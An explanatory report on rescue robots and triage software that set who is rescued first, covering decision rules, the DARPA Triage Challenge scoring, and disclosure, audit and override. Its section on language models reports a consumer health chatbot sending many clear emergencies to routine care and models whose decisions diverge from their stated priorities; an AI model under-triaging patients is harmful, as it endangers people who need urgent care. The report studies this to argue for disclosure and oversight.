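# Machines That Decide Who Is Rescued First: Disclosure, Audit, Human Override and Accountability

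## What does it mean for a machine to decide who is rescued first?

Triage means sorting casualties by urgency and by what rescuers can do for them when there are too many to help at once. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the Napoleonic period, gave the practice its best-known rule: treat the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, notes that armies had always sorted their wounded, and that Larrey's contribution was to disregard rank. Basu adds that refusing to sort does not avoid the problem, because a service with limited capacity would then treat people in the order they arrived or shouted.

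Software, drones and ground robots now do parts of this work. A *rescue authority*, such as a fire service, a hospital network or an army medical unit, chooses and deploys the system and is accountable for it. A *developer* builds and supplies the system, and an *operator* supervises it during the rescue and can intervene. The system's *decision rule*, a procedure written by people or learned from data, turns estimates about casualties into a *priority order*, a ranked list of casualties to rescue. A machine decides who is rescued first to the extent that rescuers, or the machine itself, follow that list.

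### Triage before machines

The most widely used method for mass-casualty incidents in the United States is START (simple triage and rapid treatment). A hospital and a fire department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the rescuer first asks everyone who can walk to go to a designated area and gives them green tags. Of the rest, anyone who does not breathe even after the rescuer opens the airway gets a black tag. A red tag, for immediate care, goes to anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute, has poor circulation (no pulse at the wrist, or skin that takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after pressure) or cannot follow simple commands. Everyone else gets a yellow tag and can wait a little.

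START is quick, but it can miss serious injuries. A paramedic interviewed for Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021) noted that a person with a gunshot wound to the chest may still be able to walk, and so is tagged green, the category for minor injuries.

In *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), a US expert committee proposed a fuller method called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). Rescuers go first to people who lie still or bleed heavily, then to those who can wave, and last to those who can walk. Before assigning a colour, they do anything fast that may save a life, such as stopping a major haemorrhage. Following the decision chart in the handout *SALT Triage*, they then check response to commands, pulse, breathing and bleeding. A casualty who fails any of these checks is red if "likely to survive given current resources", and otherwise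 grey, or "expectant". The same injury can therefore be red at one scene and grey at another. The committee illustrated this by comparing thirty victims and four ambulances with thirty victims and sixteen ambulances. It wanted rescuers to recheck grey casualties as help arrives. The grey category reflects a large change of aim, from the best outcome for each patient in ordinary emergency care to the best outcome for the greatest number.

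Neither method produces a full ranking. Some red casualties need help sooner than others, and SALT leaves the people on the scene to choose among them. A robot that can carry one person at a time needs a finer order. The closest earlier method to a machine ranking is the Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary algorithm that computes a numerical priority from each casualty's physiology and the resources available. In its creators' simulations, it gave more expected survivors than START, but *Mass Casualty Triage* notes that the same panel of experts was used both to develop the rule and to validate it.

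Human triage is also a weak standard of comparison. After a train crash in 2002, researchers compared the START tags of 132 patients with their later outcomes. Rescuers had tagged 64 correctly, ranked 65 as too urgent (*over-triage*) and ranked 3 as not urgent enough (*under-triage*). Over-triage can endanger patients, because a red tag on someone who could wait takes a place from someone who cannot. An earlier synthesis of mass-casualty incidents found that patients fared worse almost in proportion to over-triage. The committee also warned that the field has no accepted measure of a correct triage decision, which makes it hard to show that any system, human or automated, is better than another.

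### Sense, estimate, rank, act

Any system that sets a priority order senses the scene, estimates each casualty's condition and prospects, ranks the casualties by its decision rule, and acts on the ranking or hands it to someone who will. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation in general into much the same four steps. In that model, designers can automate each step separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. A rescue robot can therefore have a different level of autonomy at each step.

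A good example is the system a University of Pennsylvania team built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US defence research competition. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that spots people from above and gives each one an identity number, treating detections within two metres of each other as the same person. Ground robots then go to each casualty. One of their methods estimates heart rate from about ten seconds of video, using the slight changes in skin colour caused by each pulse of blood. A model trained on images and text looks for injuries. The results appear on a map that responders carry, where the colour of each icon shows severity. The system does not rank casualties beyond these colours, and people carry out the rescues. Sensing and estimation are largely automatic,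 though a person triggers the vital-sign measurements once the robot is in position.

Most of the uncertainty enters through the estimate. The field tests in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) used 20 simulated casualties, a mix of volunteers and manikins, in fog, dust and noise. A few were partly hidden under debris or inside vehicles. No single sensor can capture everything in such conditions, so the software combined several incomplete readings into probabilities about each person's state. In the related trials of *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), robots had up to thirty minutes to locate, assess and report casualties without human intervention. The task did not include rescue, but a robot that visits people one after another still imposes an order, since the last person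 it assesses is the last to appear on rescuers' maps.

### Advising, deciding by default and acting alone

A system that only advises leaves the choice to a person. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the battlefield, which combines drone video with body-worn sensors to sort casualties into low, mild and severe injury. Its reported accuracy of 85.7% is for recognising actions such as limping, crawling and collapsing, which healthy cadets performed from a script. For some of the injuries, the team altered the cadets' vital signs with a model trained on intensive-care records. A medic would be taking advice from a system that has not been tested on real casualties.

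Other systems produce an order that stands unless an operator changes it. If the operator is busy or out of contact, the machine's list becomes the order of rescue. The most autonomous systems rank casualties and act on the ranking themselves, so a robot sets off for its first casualty without waiting for anyone's approval.

These degrees of authority describe the machine's role in ranking casualties, which is separate from how the robot is controlled. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* (2023) classifies robots as teleoperated, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. An operator may steer a teleoperated robot towards the casualty that software ranked first, while a self-driving vehicle may follow a list that a doctor wrote. The line between advising and deciding is also blurred. A medic who cannot see the casualties has little evidence to weigh against the machine's advice. *Automation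 bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, can also turn advice into a decision without any change to the software.

### The flood example

An invented case shows what the ranking step involves. Three people, A, B and C, are stranded in a flood. One robot can bring in one person every ten minutes, and it found them in alphabetical order. Its software estimates each person's chance of survival, depending on when the robot collects them:

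| Casualty | Collected at 10 minutes | Collected at 20 minutes | Collected at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A is in fair condition and can wait. B is in danger and getting worse fast. C is in the worst state and will probably die even if the robot goes there first.

Adding up the three chances for a given order gives the expected number of survivors, that is, the average over many floods like this one. If the robot goes to B, then C, then A, the sum is 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.70, the highest of the six possible orders. B goes first because delay costs B the most. Here are three rules that a rescue authority could reasonably adopt, with each person's chance under them:

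| Decision rule | Order | A | B | C | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected survivors | B, C, A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Sickest first | C, B, A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| First found, first served | A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 |

B does best under most expected survivors, C under sickest first, and A under first found, first served. A's chance is the same under most expected survivors and sickest first, so only B and C have a stake in the choice between those two rules. Sickest first raises C's chance by 0.10 and lowers B's by 0.30.

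The choice between the three rules is a moral one, and better sensors would not settle it. All three use the same robot and the same table of estimates, and the choice would remain even if the estimates were perfect. The aim of mass-casualty triage supports the first rule. The second is close to Larrey's, and people who believe the worst off have the strongest claim to help will accept some loss in the total for it. The third requires no judgement about anyone's prospects, so errors in the estimates cannot distort it, but it makes survival depend on where the robot happened to start. Somebody chooses between these rules, even if only by leaving a default setting unchanged.

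The technical part still matters. If A's chance at 30 minutes were 0.74 instead of 0.80, the order with the most expected survivors would become B, A, C, and C would drop from second place to last even though its own estimates had not changed. The choice of what to estimate can also favour a rule before any ranking begins. For example, a map that colours casualties by severity fits sickest first quite well, but it does not show how fast each one is declining, which is needed to find the order with the most expected survivors.

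More resources would shrink the problem. Three robots could bring in all three people at ten minutes, for 1.90 expected survivors, and no rule about whom to rescue first would be needed.

### Transparency, audit, override and contestability

Suppose the robot goes to B first, and C dies.

*Transparency* means making the decision rule, its inputs and its known errors available to those who need them, in a form they can use. In the flood, the operator would know beforehand that the robot maximises expected survivors, what it measures and how often its estimates are wrong. Transparency in this sense is broader than interpretability or explainability. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "interpretable" if people can understand it directly, and "explainable" if a second model reconstructs how it works. Either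 property helps with transparency, but an operator can't learn from either how often the system mistakes a B for a C.

An *audit* is a check of the rule and its results, before or after use, by someone who did not build the system. An auditor might find that the software consistently underrates the chances of people in C's condition. The auditor needs a *decision log* to examine a particular rescue. This is a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, estimated, ranked and did, and of every human intervention.

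An *override* is an operator's change to the priority order or to the action that follows from it. The operator sees on camera that B has climbed onto a roof, and sends the robot to C instead. Of the four, an override is the most likely to help C that day, but it depends on one person's judgement under pressure, and the operator may be wrong about the roof.

*Contestability* means that the people affected, or someone acting for them, can in practice challenge a decision and have it changed or redressed. In a fast rescue, C has little chance to appeal while in the water, so the challenge will mostly come afterwards from C's family, who may ask for a review, an admission of error or compensation.

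A system can have some of these and lack the others. An operator may be able to override the list without knowing why it is in that order. A rescue authority may publish its full rule but give C's family nobody to complain to. An auditor may approve a rule that works well on average, even if the family is right that it failed in this case.

### What research on rescue-robot ethics has covered

Little research addresses these questions. A 2021 scoping review of rescue-robot ethics (a survey that maps how much research exists on the subject) searched five databases and retrieved 429 entries, but only six papers met its criteria. It identified seven themes in them: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Transparency and override were not separate themes. The search required the word "ethics" together with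 "rescue robot" or "disaster robot", so it would have missed most work on dispatch software or hospital triage.

Fairness came up most often, in four of the six papers. In one of them, Brandão and colleagues imagined a drone that searches outwards from a base in a city centre full of students. It quickly finds many people, most of them young, but is late to find older residents elsewhere, who are less likely to survive the wait. The example applies the rule of "first found, first served" to a whole city and suggests that the rule is less neutral than it sounds.

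Later reviews have found more, though mostly in neighbouring fields. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* repeated the count of six in 2023 and found no case of designers explicitly building ethics into a search-and-rescue robot. Dhara and Radianti (2025), in *Ethical and Safety Concerns for UAV-Assisted Data Collection for Disaster Management*, still called for a literature review and expert consultation on disaster drones. Lim and colleagues found 33 papers on AI in emergency healthcare, 29 of which discussed transparency or a related idea. They judged most of the discussion superficial and noted that it rarely dealt with urgency, which sets emergencies apart. The technical literature is far larger. In August 2026 Peralta, Msheik and colleagues, in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, counted 168 studies of methods and systems, but only two reported a prospective test in real-world conditions.

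## How far do machines already set the order of rescue?

At the end of 2026, rescue robots can find casualties, assign each an urgency category and recommend who should leave first. People still treat the casualties and choose whom to treat next. The most detailed public evidence for this division of labour comes from the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held it from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas.

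### The final in Texas

DARPA had run two earlier rounds. According to DARPA (2025), robots in the second round searched a staged aircraft crash and a night ambush, and medics worked with them for the first time. The 2026 final focused on that partnership. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, teams began with four tests, called gates: finding casualties, spotting severe bleeding and breathing trouble within five minutes, assessing injuries, and measuring vital signs from a distance. The best four teams advanced to semi-finals with two 25-minute scenarios, a tornado at an open-air market by day and an attack on a military base by night. The top two then competed at a simulated infrastructure site with civilian and military casualties.

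About 500 volunteers played the casualties. They wore artificial wounds and warmed artificial blood, which cooled on the ground as real blood does. Each volunteer wore an earpiece and received cues to act as if their condition was getting worse. Actors cannot fake an abnormal pulse, so for the vital-signs test the organisers used athletes on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of around 40 beats per minute.

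RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. Its drones searched open ground with colour and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. Three robot dogs, Boston Dynamics Spot machines named Apollo, Balto and Cairo, covered places the drones could not see, such as inside buildings and under vehicles. Like the Pennsylvania team's robots, the dogs estimated pulse from skin colour. A dog extended its arm and pointed a camera at the casualty's forehead and cheeks from at least two metres away. A 3D camera tracked the chest to count breaths. The medics' phones and tablets showed each casualty as a coloured pin on a map.

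Software called Morty turned the readings into an evacuation priority. The news site Infobae, drawing on an Ars Technica report, says the team supplied Morty with statistics from real trauma cases. In Herschbach's (2026) article for the university's news site, the team's leader, Derek Paley, describes its core software as an inference engine that combines historical data with live observations. It estimates both conditions that the sensors can observe and conditions they cannot. Cameras cannot see internal bleeding, for example, but a fast pulse and growing confusion make it more likely.

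DARPA also sent in two medics without robots as a baseline. They found about half of the casualties, while RoboScout and its medics found all of them. The robots in the semi-finals also worked with two medics, according to UA.News' *Команда из Мэриленда выиграла $1,5 млн в конкурсе DARPA*, another summary of the Ars Technica report, so the advantage did not come from extra people.

The difference may have come partly from extra time. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), medics entered ten minutes into a run, after the drones had started searching. The press accounts do not report how long the baseline pair had, or how many of the people they missed were in urgent need. The casualty numbers are also unclear, since TecnoAndroid gives both 54 and 34 for the tornado market. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the teams had "decisively proven" that humans and machines together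 do best. One baseline pair in a simulation is too little evidence for that claim, but finding everyone instead of half is a large difference, and casualties have to be found before anyone can rank them.

The result also suggests that a ranking needs repeated checks. In the last scenario, RoboScout stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities, and found three people with hidden internal bleeding who had seemed stable at first. Its opponent DART, a drone-only team from the research organisation Battelle, was extremely fast but assessed each casualty only once. DART lost, although it had won both earlier rounds and DARPA lists it as the winner of three of the four separate tests ("gates") in Texas, including rapid triage and trauma assessment. Reassessment may explain only part of the outcome, because this was a contest between two teams and RoboScout's dogs could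 also go where DART's drones could not. The timing of the review also suited the scoring rules, which graded evacuation priorities against each casualty's condition in the last five minutes.

RoboScout's operators steered the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run, and 40% was the most manual control a team could use without losing a bonus. Technical limits probably also explain part of the figure. Paley admitted that nothing worked on the first day, and the team retrained its models overnight.

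### What the rules reward

DARPA's competition rules can be read as a small piece of policy on machine triage, because developers build what a competition pays for. The rules treat the autonomy of the triage software separately from the autonomy of the robots' movement.

On every course, the software had to locate people, assess their condition and assign their categories without human help. Team members could not mark a region of an image, take a photo, or confirm or reject a category the system proposed. Once a robot was on the course, the supervisor at the base station could do little except steer or stop it. These limits make sense for measuring software, since the score would otherwise partly measure the engineers' performance. However, the competition did not test whether a supervisor who spots a wrong category can correct it in time, which a rescue authority would want to know.

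The rules made one exception, which let teams design their systems to take in updates from the medics on the course. A medic beside a casualty could therefore correct the system, though the person at the screen still could not.

The rules rewarded teams whose robots moved autonomously but did not require autonomy throughout. In the runs with medics, a team earned 15 extra points if nobody steered its robots for at least 60% of the time. DARPA measured this by counting the seconds an operator spent within a marked zone around the controls. The bonus therefore did not depend on who decided the triage categories, which the software did in any case. To reach these runs, a team needed a place in the top four and 60% autonomy in each run through the first three gates. DARPA's public summary, *Systems Competition*, describes this as passing the gates "at full autonomy", which overstates how independent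 the robots had to be.

The remaining points in the runs with medics came from five measures:

| Points | What earned them |
|---|---|
| 20 | Severely injured casualties whom medics reached in time |
| 25 | Fast and accurate location of casualties by the machines |
| 25 | Fast and accurate first urgency category from the machines |
| 15 | Accurate evacuation priority after first assessment and treatment |
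| 15 | Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

DARPA's results page describes the grand prize as going to the team with the most lives saved, but reaching people in time accounted for only a fifth of the basic score. The autonomy bonus was worth as much as reaching three-quarters of the severely injured. If a team could have reached all of them by steering its robots for half the run, but only a quarter by steering less, both approaches would have earned the same points, provided its other scores stayed the same. In practice, better steering would probably have raised those scores too, so the example overstates the conflict, but a rescue authority would hardly give autonomy that much weight in a real disaster.

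The score for the first urgency category also affects how sure a system should be before it reports. A correct category earned one unit of credit for every five-second interval left on the scoring clock, and a wrong one lost half a unit per interval. If the software gives a category a probability *p* of being right, the expected gain per interval is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. A system that was only 40% sure would therefore score better on average by reporting than by not reporting. Waiting for a better look could be better still, since the gate for rapid triage accepted only one report per casualty, and DARPA capped the number of reports to discourage guessing. Speed matters in the first minutes of a disaster, so a low threshold may be right. With a penalty of three units, the threshold would rise to 75%, and medics would see fewer pins but could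 trust each one more.

A system that classified a bleeding casualty as non-urgent received the same penalty as one that classified a healthy person as urgent, although under-triage of that kind can be fatal within minutes. Over-triage also harms people, but there is no obvious reason to penalise the two errors equally.

### The decision rule inside the scoring

DARPA chose much of the decision rule when it defined the correct answers. The quick first categories flag severe bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes and breathing problems that need it within ten. A living casualty counts as non-urgent if expected to survive at least 25 minutes without help.

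Evacuation priority depends almost entirely on alertness and the ability to walk. Living people who neither speak nor move get priority 1, and those whose speech and movement are both abnormal get priority 2. People who are alert but cannot walk get priority 3. People who can walk and the dead both get priority 4. No category corresponds to SALT's grey tag, which is for people unlikely to survive with the resources at hand.

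In the flood example, suppose C is unconscious, B talks clearly but cannot stand, and A can still walk. DARPA's evacuation categories would then produce the order C, B, A. This "sickest first" order leaves B waiting because the category definitions do not include how fast a casualty is getting worse. Someone with internal bleeding who still talks normally would also be placed in priority 3, at least until the next assessment, which helps explain why RoboScout's second look mattered.

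The wording also has gaps. If the definitions are read literally, a person who twitches but makes no sound fits neither priority 1, which requires no movement, nor priority 2, which requires abnormal speech or sounds. That person drops to priority 3, alongside people who are alert. The judges may well have handled such cases sensibly, but any developer who trained software to match the written definitions would have built the gap into it.

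In the final, 60% accuracy on evacuation priority was the minimum for one $12,500 prize, at the gate for trauma assessment, though some accounts treat it as the standard for evacuation priority. To win the $300,000 or $150,000 prize for overall performance at the gates, a team had to pass any three of four benchmarks, so it could miss this one and still win. The grand prize had no accuracy minimum of its own and went to the team that scored highest in the last round.

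Under a 60% floor, a system could assign four in ten casualties to the wrong category and still qualify. Human rescuers are not clearly more accurate, since those at the 2002 train crash tagged just under half of their patients correctly. But those patients had real injuries and the categories were different, so the comparison shows only that 60% is not absurdly low.

### How medics used the list

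Medics chose whom to treat throughout the final. Tucker (2026) describes that choice in a Virginia rehearsal, which staged a pile-up of 13 vehicles with two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs searched the scene for ten minutes before two medics went in. On the map, red pins marked people in high need, yellow pins people in lower need and black pins the dead. The medic James Martin read the map and photos from the sideline, then told his partner, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1." Later he took a red casualty and sent her to a yellow one.

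The software had sorted the casualties into colours but had not ranked them completely, and the medics agreed among themselves who would treat whom. Martin still chose his first casualty before he had seen any of them himself, so almost everything he knew came from the machines. If the software had marked a living person black, he would have needed some other reason to check. Once on the course, he could gather evidence himself. While treating a manikin with a severed arm, he cut away the clothes and found a far worse bleed in the upper thigh. He said afterwards that the casualty would not have survived that injury without immediate care.

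The Texas rules came closer to letting a machine decide. Besides a category for each casualty, every team's system had to submit a list of people for the first evacuation vehicles, which had between 4 and 12 seats depending on the scenario. The supervisor could not enter or edit reports by hand, though a team could let the medics' updates influence the list. Unlike sorting by colour, such a list excludes everyone who does not get a seat. No vehicle actually left with the people listed, and Infobae reports that the medics decided whom to evacuate. The final therefore tested whether software can draw up such a list, but not what happens when rescuers have to follow it. DARPA studies delegating such decisions to algorithms in a separate programme, In the Moment.

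### From actors to real emergencies

Jeremy Pamplin, the physician who runs the Triage Challenge, says that the teams' models still need checking on real patients. One reason is that robots examine people less thoroughly than medics do. A speaker in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* says that a medic will often roll a casualty over and feel for blood on the back. The robots do not do this, and the challenge's rules forbade them to touch anyone. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the RoboScout team, says in University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots also miss unusual cases absent from their training data, which people are good at recognising.

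In the 2025 round of a parallel contest for software alone, DARPA gave teams anonymised physiological data from people with real injuries, and their algorithms had to predict who would need a life-saving intervention. The 2026 final added resource allocation, and a team called Disruptors won $1 million. The algorithms need sensors already placed on the casualties, so they address who gets treated next, after rescuers have dealt with the most urgent cases.

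Robots that carry people out are further away. In May 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) reported that the agency was inviting proposals for machines that could drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. Pamplin also sees physical rescue as the next step, and warns that moving someone without knowing what is wrong can injure or kill them. A robot like the one in the flood example, which ranks three people and then collects them, is still hypothetical.

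*Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) reports that users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on CLARKE, a system that colours each building on a map by the severity of its damage. CLARKE assesses buildings and does not rank people, but a search team that starts with the worst-damaged street will reach the residents of other streets later, including anyone injured in a house that looks intact. The responders choose where to go, so they can depart from the map when they have better information, such as a call from a trapped resident.

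Software can help to order the queues in emergency call centres and hospital emergency departments. A program that automatically sends the next free ambulance to the caller at the top of its list sets the order, even if a dispatcher could have moved another caller up. A program that only suggests an urgency level leaves the order to the triage nurse who enters the level. The dispatcher's or nurse's power to change the ranking is most useful when they can see or hear something the program did not take into account, such as a caller who is getting short of breath.

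## Why should the decision rule be disclosed?

Suppose triage software estimates a 15% chance that a casualty is in critical condition. Whether the medic's map should show a red pin depends on how bad it would be to miss a critical casualty, compared with raising a false alarm. No sensor can measure that, but the decision rule has to contain an answer. Unless that answer is disclosed, the people whose lives depend on it will not know what it is or who chose it.

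### How a value hides in a number

Call the probability *p*, the cost of missing a critical casualty c_FN (for false negative) and the cost of a false alarm c_FP (for false positive). If the system does not flag the casualty, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. If it does, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Flagging is therefore the better choice whenever

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.20. The casualty at 15% gets a red pin at the first threshold but not at the second.

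If the estimates are accurate, about 15 of every 100 such casualties are critical. Flagging all 100 produces about 85 false alarms, and flagging none misses about 15 critical people. If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, those misses weigh as much as 135 false alarms, so the system should flag everyone. At 4 to 1, they weigh as much as 60, so it should flag no one. An engineer who moves the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore switches the system from flagging all these casualties to flagging none, even if the change looked like routine tuning. DARPA's scoring for first urgency categories penalised both errors equally, which amounts to a ratio of 1 to 1 and a threshold of 0.50.

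No single ratio is right in every situation. A false alarm does little harm while ambulances stand idle, but when they are scarce it may take a place from someone who is dying, so the threshold should then be higher. A rescue authority that discloses one number without the conditions for changing it has therefore disclosed only part of its rule. The formula also determines only whom to flag, so ranking A, B and C in the flood example requires further choices.

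Developers' expertise in sensors and software gives them no authority to decide how many false alarms a missed casualty is worth, and they can't assume that the public would agree with their choice. Luptakova and Voorhoeve put priority-setting dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in the UK, and the great majority gave answers that fit none of the commonly used principles. Even when the groups were of equal size, 44% did not always put the more severe condition first. Most of those who always did also rejected unlimited aggregation, the idea that enough small burdens can always outweigh a very large one. The threshold formula relies on this idea, because it lets enough wasted trips outweigh any missed casualty.

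*Interpreting public input into priority-setting* (2002) argued that bodies which turn ambiguous evidence about public values into priorities are "necessarily opaque", and that transparency is the wrong standard for them. That may be true of a committee's deliberations, since members often cannot reconstruct how they reached a view. The argument is less persuasive for the result, because a committee can publish a ratio of 9 to 1 even if it cannot fully explain why it chose that ratio.

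### The priorities inside language models

A language model may have no written ratio to publish. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

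Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to determine whether the model had failed to recognise the emergencies or had recognised them but set too high a threshold. They reused the 960 case variants and added 288 variants of textbook cases, for a total of 1,248. They ran six models at three reasoning settings each: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek.

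For each variant, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query that did not include the first answer, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They then found the threshold on the model's own probabilities that best explained its yes-or-no answers, and used it to calculate how bad the model treated a missed emergency as being, relative to an unnecessary visit. For example, a model that starts sending patients in at a probability of about 0.09 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The researchers also repeated the yes-or-no query with seven stated ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

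When nobody stated a priority, the inferred ratios showed a preference for safety that ranged from moderate to strong. They varied between models and with the same model's reasoning setting. A hospital that lowers this setting to get faster answers could therefore unintentionally change how its system weighs a missed emergency.

Yamin and colleagues write that clinicians could not easily have anticipated these defaults. That is plausible given how much the defaults vary, but the study had no human participants, so it did not test this. Asking a model is not a reliable way to learn its defaults. An earlier paper from the same group, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), found that the costs models report do not match the costs their decisions imply.

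The models were good at telling which patients were at higher risk. On the 576 variants with a clear answer, 64 of them emergencies, their AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. At high reasoning settings and with no stated priority, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

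Stating a priority often changed the decisions. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it routed correctly rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the full set, which also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Not every configuration responded equally well:

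| Configuration | Response to a stated cost ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Barely changed |
| Claude models, all reasoning settings | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes |

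Instructions worked less well in *Mind the Gap* (2026), where researchers gave models a ranking of 16 values to follow. Doing so rarely brought the models' choices closer to the ranking and often made the match worse. One cost ratio is a much simpler instruction than 16 ranked values, which may explain the difference. Even if a rescue authority publishes the instruction it gave a model, it has not shown that the model follows it.

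The study explains less about ChatGPT Health itself. The tested version is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model) or its safeguards. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so a high threshold cannot fully explain the emergencies it missed. ChatGPT Health leaned away from safety, unlike the models tested without a stated priority. Its configuration may have caused this difference, but outsiders cannot check.

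Another weakness is that the 64 clear emergencies come from only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each vignette to six other models. With the original multiple-choice instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the same cases were reworded as patients' messages and the models answered in free text, the figure was 50%, partly because many answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check. If the format can change the error rate that much, the ratios from yes-or-no answers may not hold for a system that talks to callers. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients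 needed emergency care. The inferred ratios describe how a model acts on its own estimates, so real patients could face a different trade-off.

Models also differ in ways that have little to do with values. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. The models that under-triaged more also over-triaged more, at 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.3% respectively. If only their thresholds had differed, the models that missed more would have raised fewer false alarms, so the pattern points to a difference in accuracy. A published cost ratio would not reveal this difference, so the rescue authority has to disclose error rates as well.

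### Reasons for the people who lose

In the flood example, C is worse off under the "most expected survivors" rule than under "sickest first". C's family may never agree that the authority chose the right rule, but if it is disclosed, they can at least consider the reason, which is that the authority accepted a small loss for C to get a much larger gain for B. If the rule is secret, the authority is asking them to accept the loss without any reason.

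The best-known account of what such people deserve comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who call it "accountability for reasonableness". They developed it for health systems that must decide which treatments to fund. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, starts from the failure of an earlier approach, in which national commissions wrote down general principles for rationing. Critics found the principles too vague to settle real cases. Reasonable people also disagree about the principles themselves, such as how much priority the worst off should get. Daniels argues that they may still be able to agree on a fair process. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for one:

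- Publicity: the decision and the grounds for it are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant to meeting needs fairly.
- Revisability: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Daniels argues for publicity, writing that "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". People should not have to accept decisions about their well-being without knowing the grounds. For a rescue system, publicity would require disclosing the cost ratio and the reasons for it. A requirement that reasons be relevant would rule out ranking someone lower because rescuing them would worsen the service's performance figures.

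Several health systems use the framework, including those of Canada, New Zealand and Sweden, and it influenced how NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, handles social values. *A proposal for formal fairness requirements in triage emergency departments* takes a similar approach to everyday emergency triage, which is closer to rescue. It proposes publicity, accessibility, relevance, standardisability and accountability as requirements.

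Daniels's framework fits machines awkwardly in one respect, because it does not ask decision-makers to state all their principles in advance. He expects good reasons to emerge as they face real cases. A committee can work that way, but a robot needs a threshold before it reaches its first casualty. The authority therefore has to justify the threshold earlier than Daniels would require of a committee, and then revise it as cases come in.

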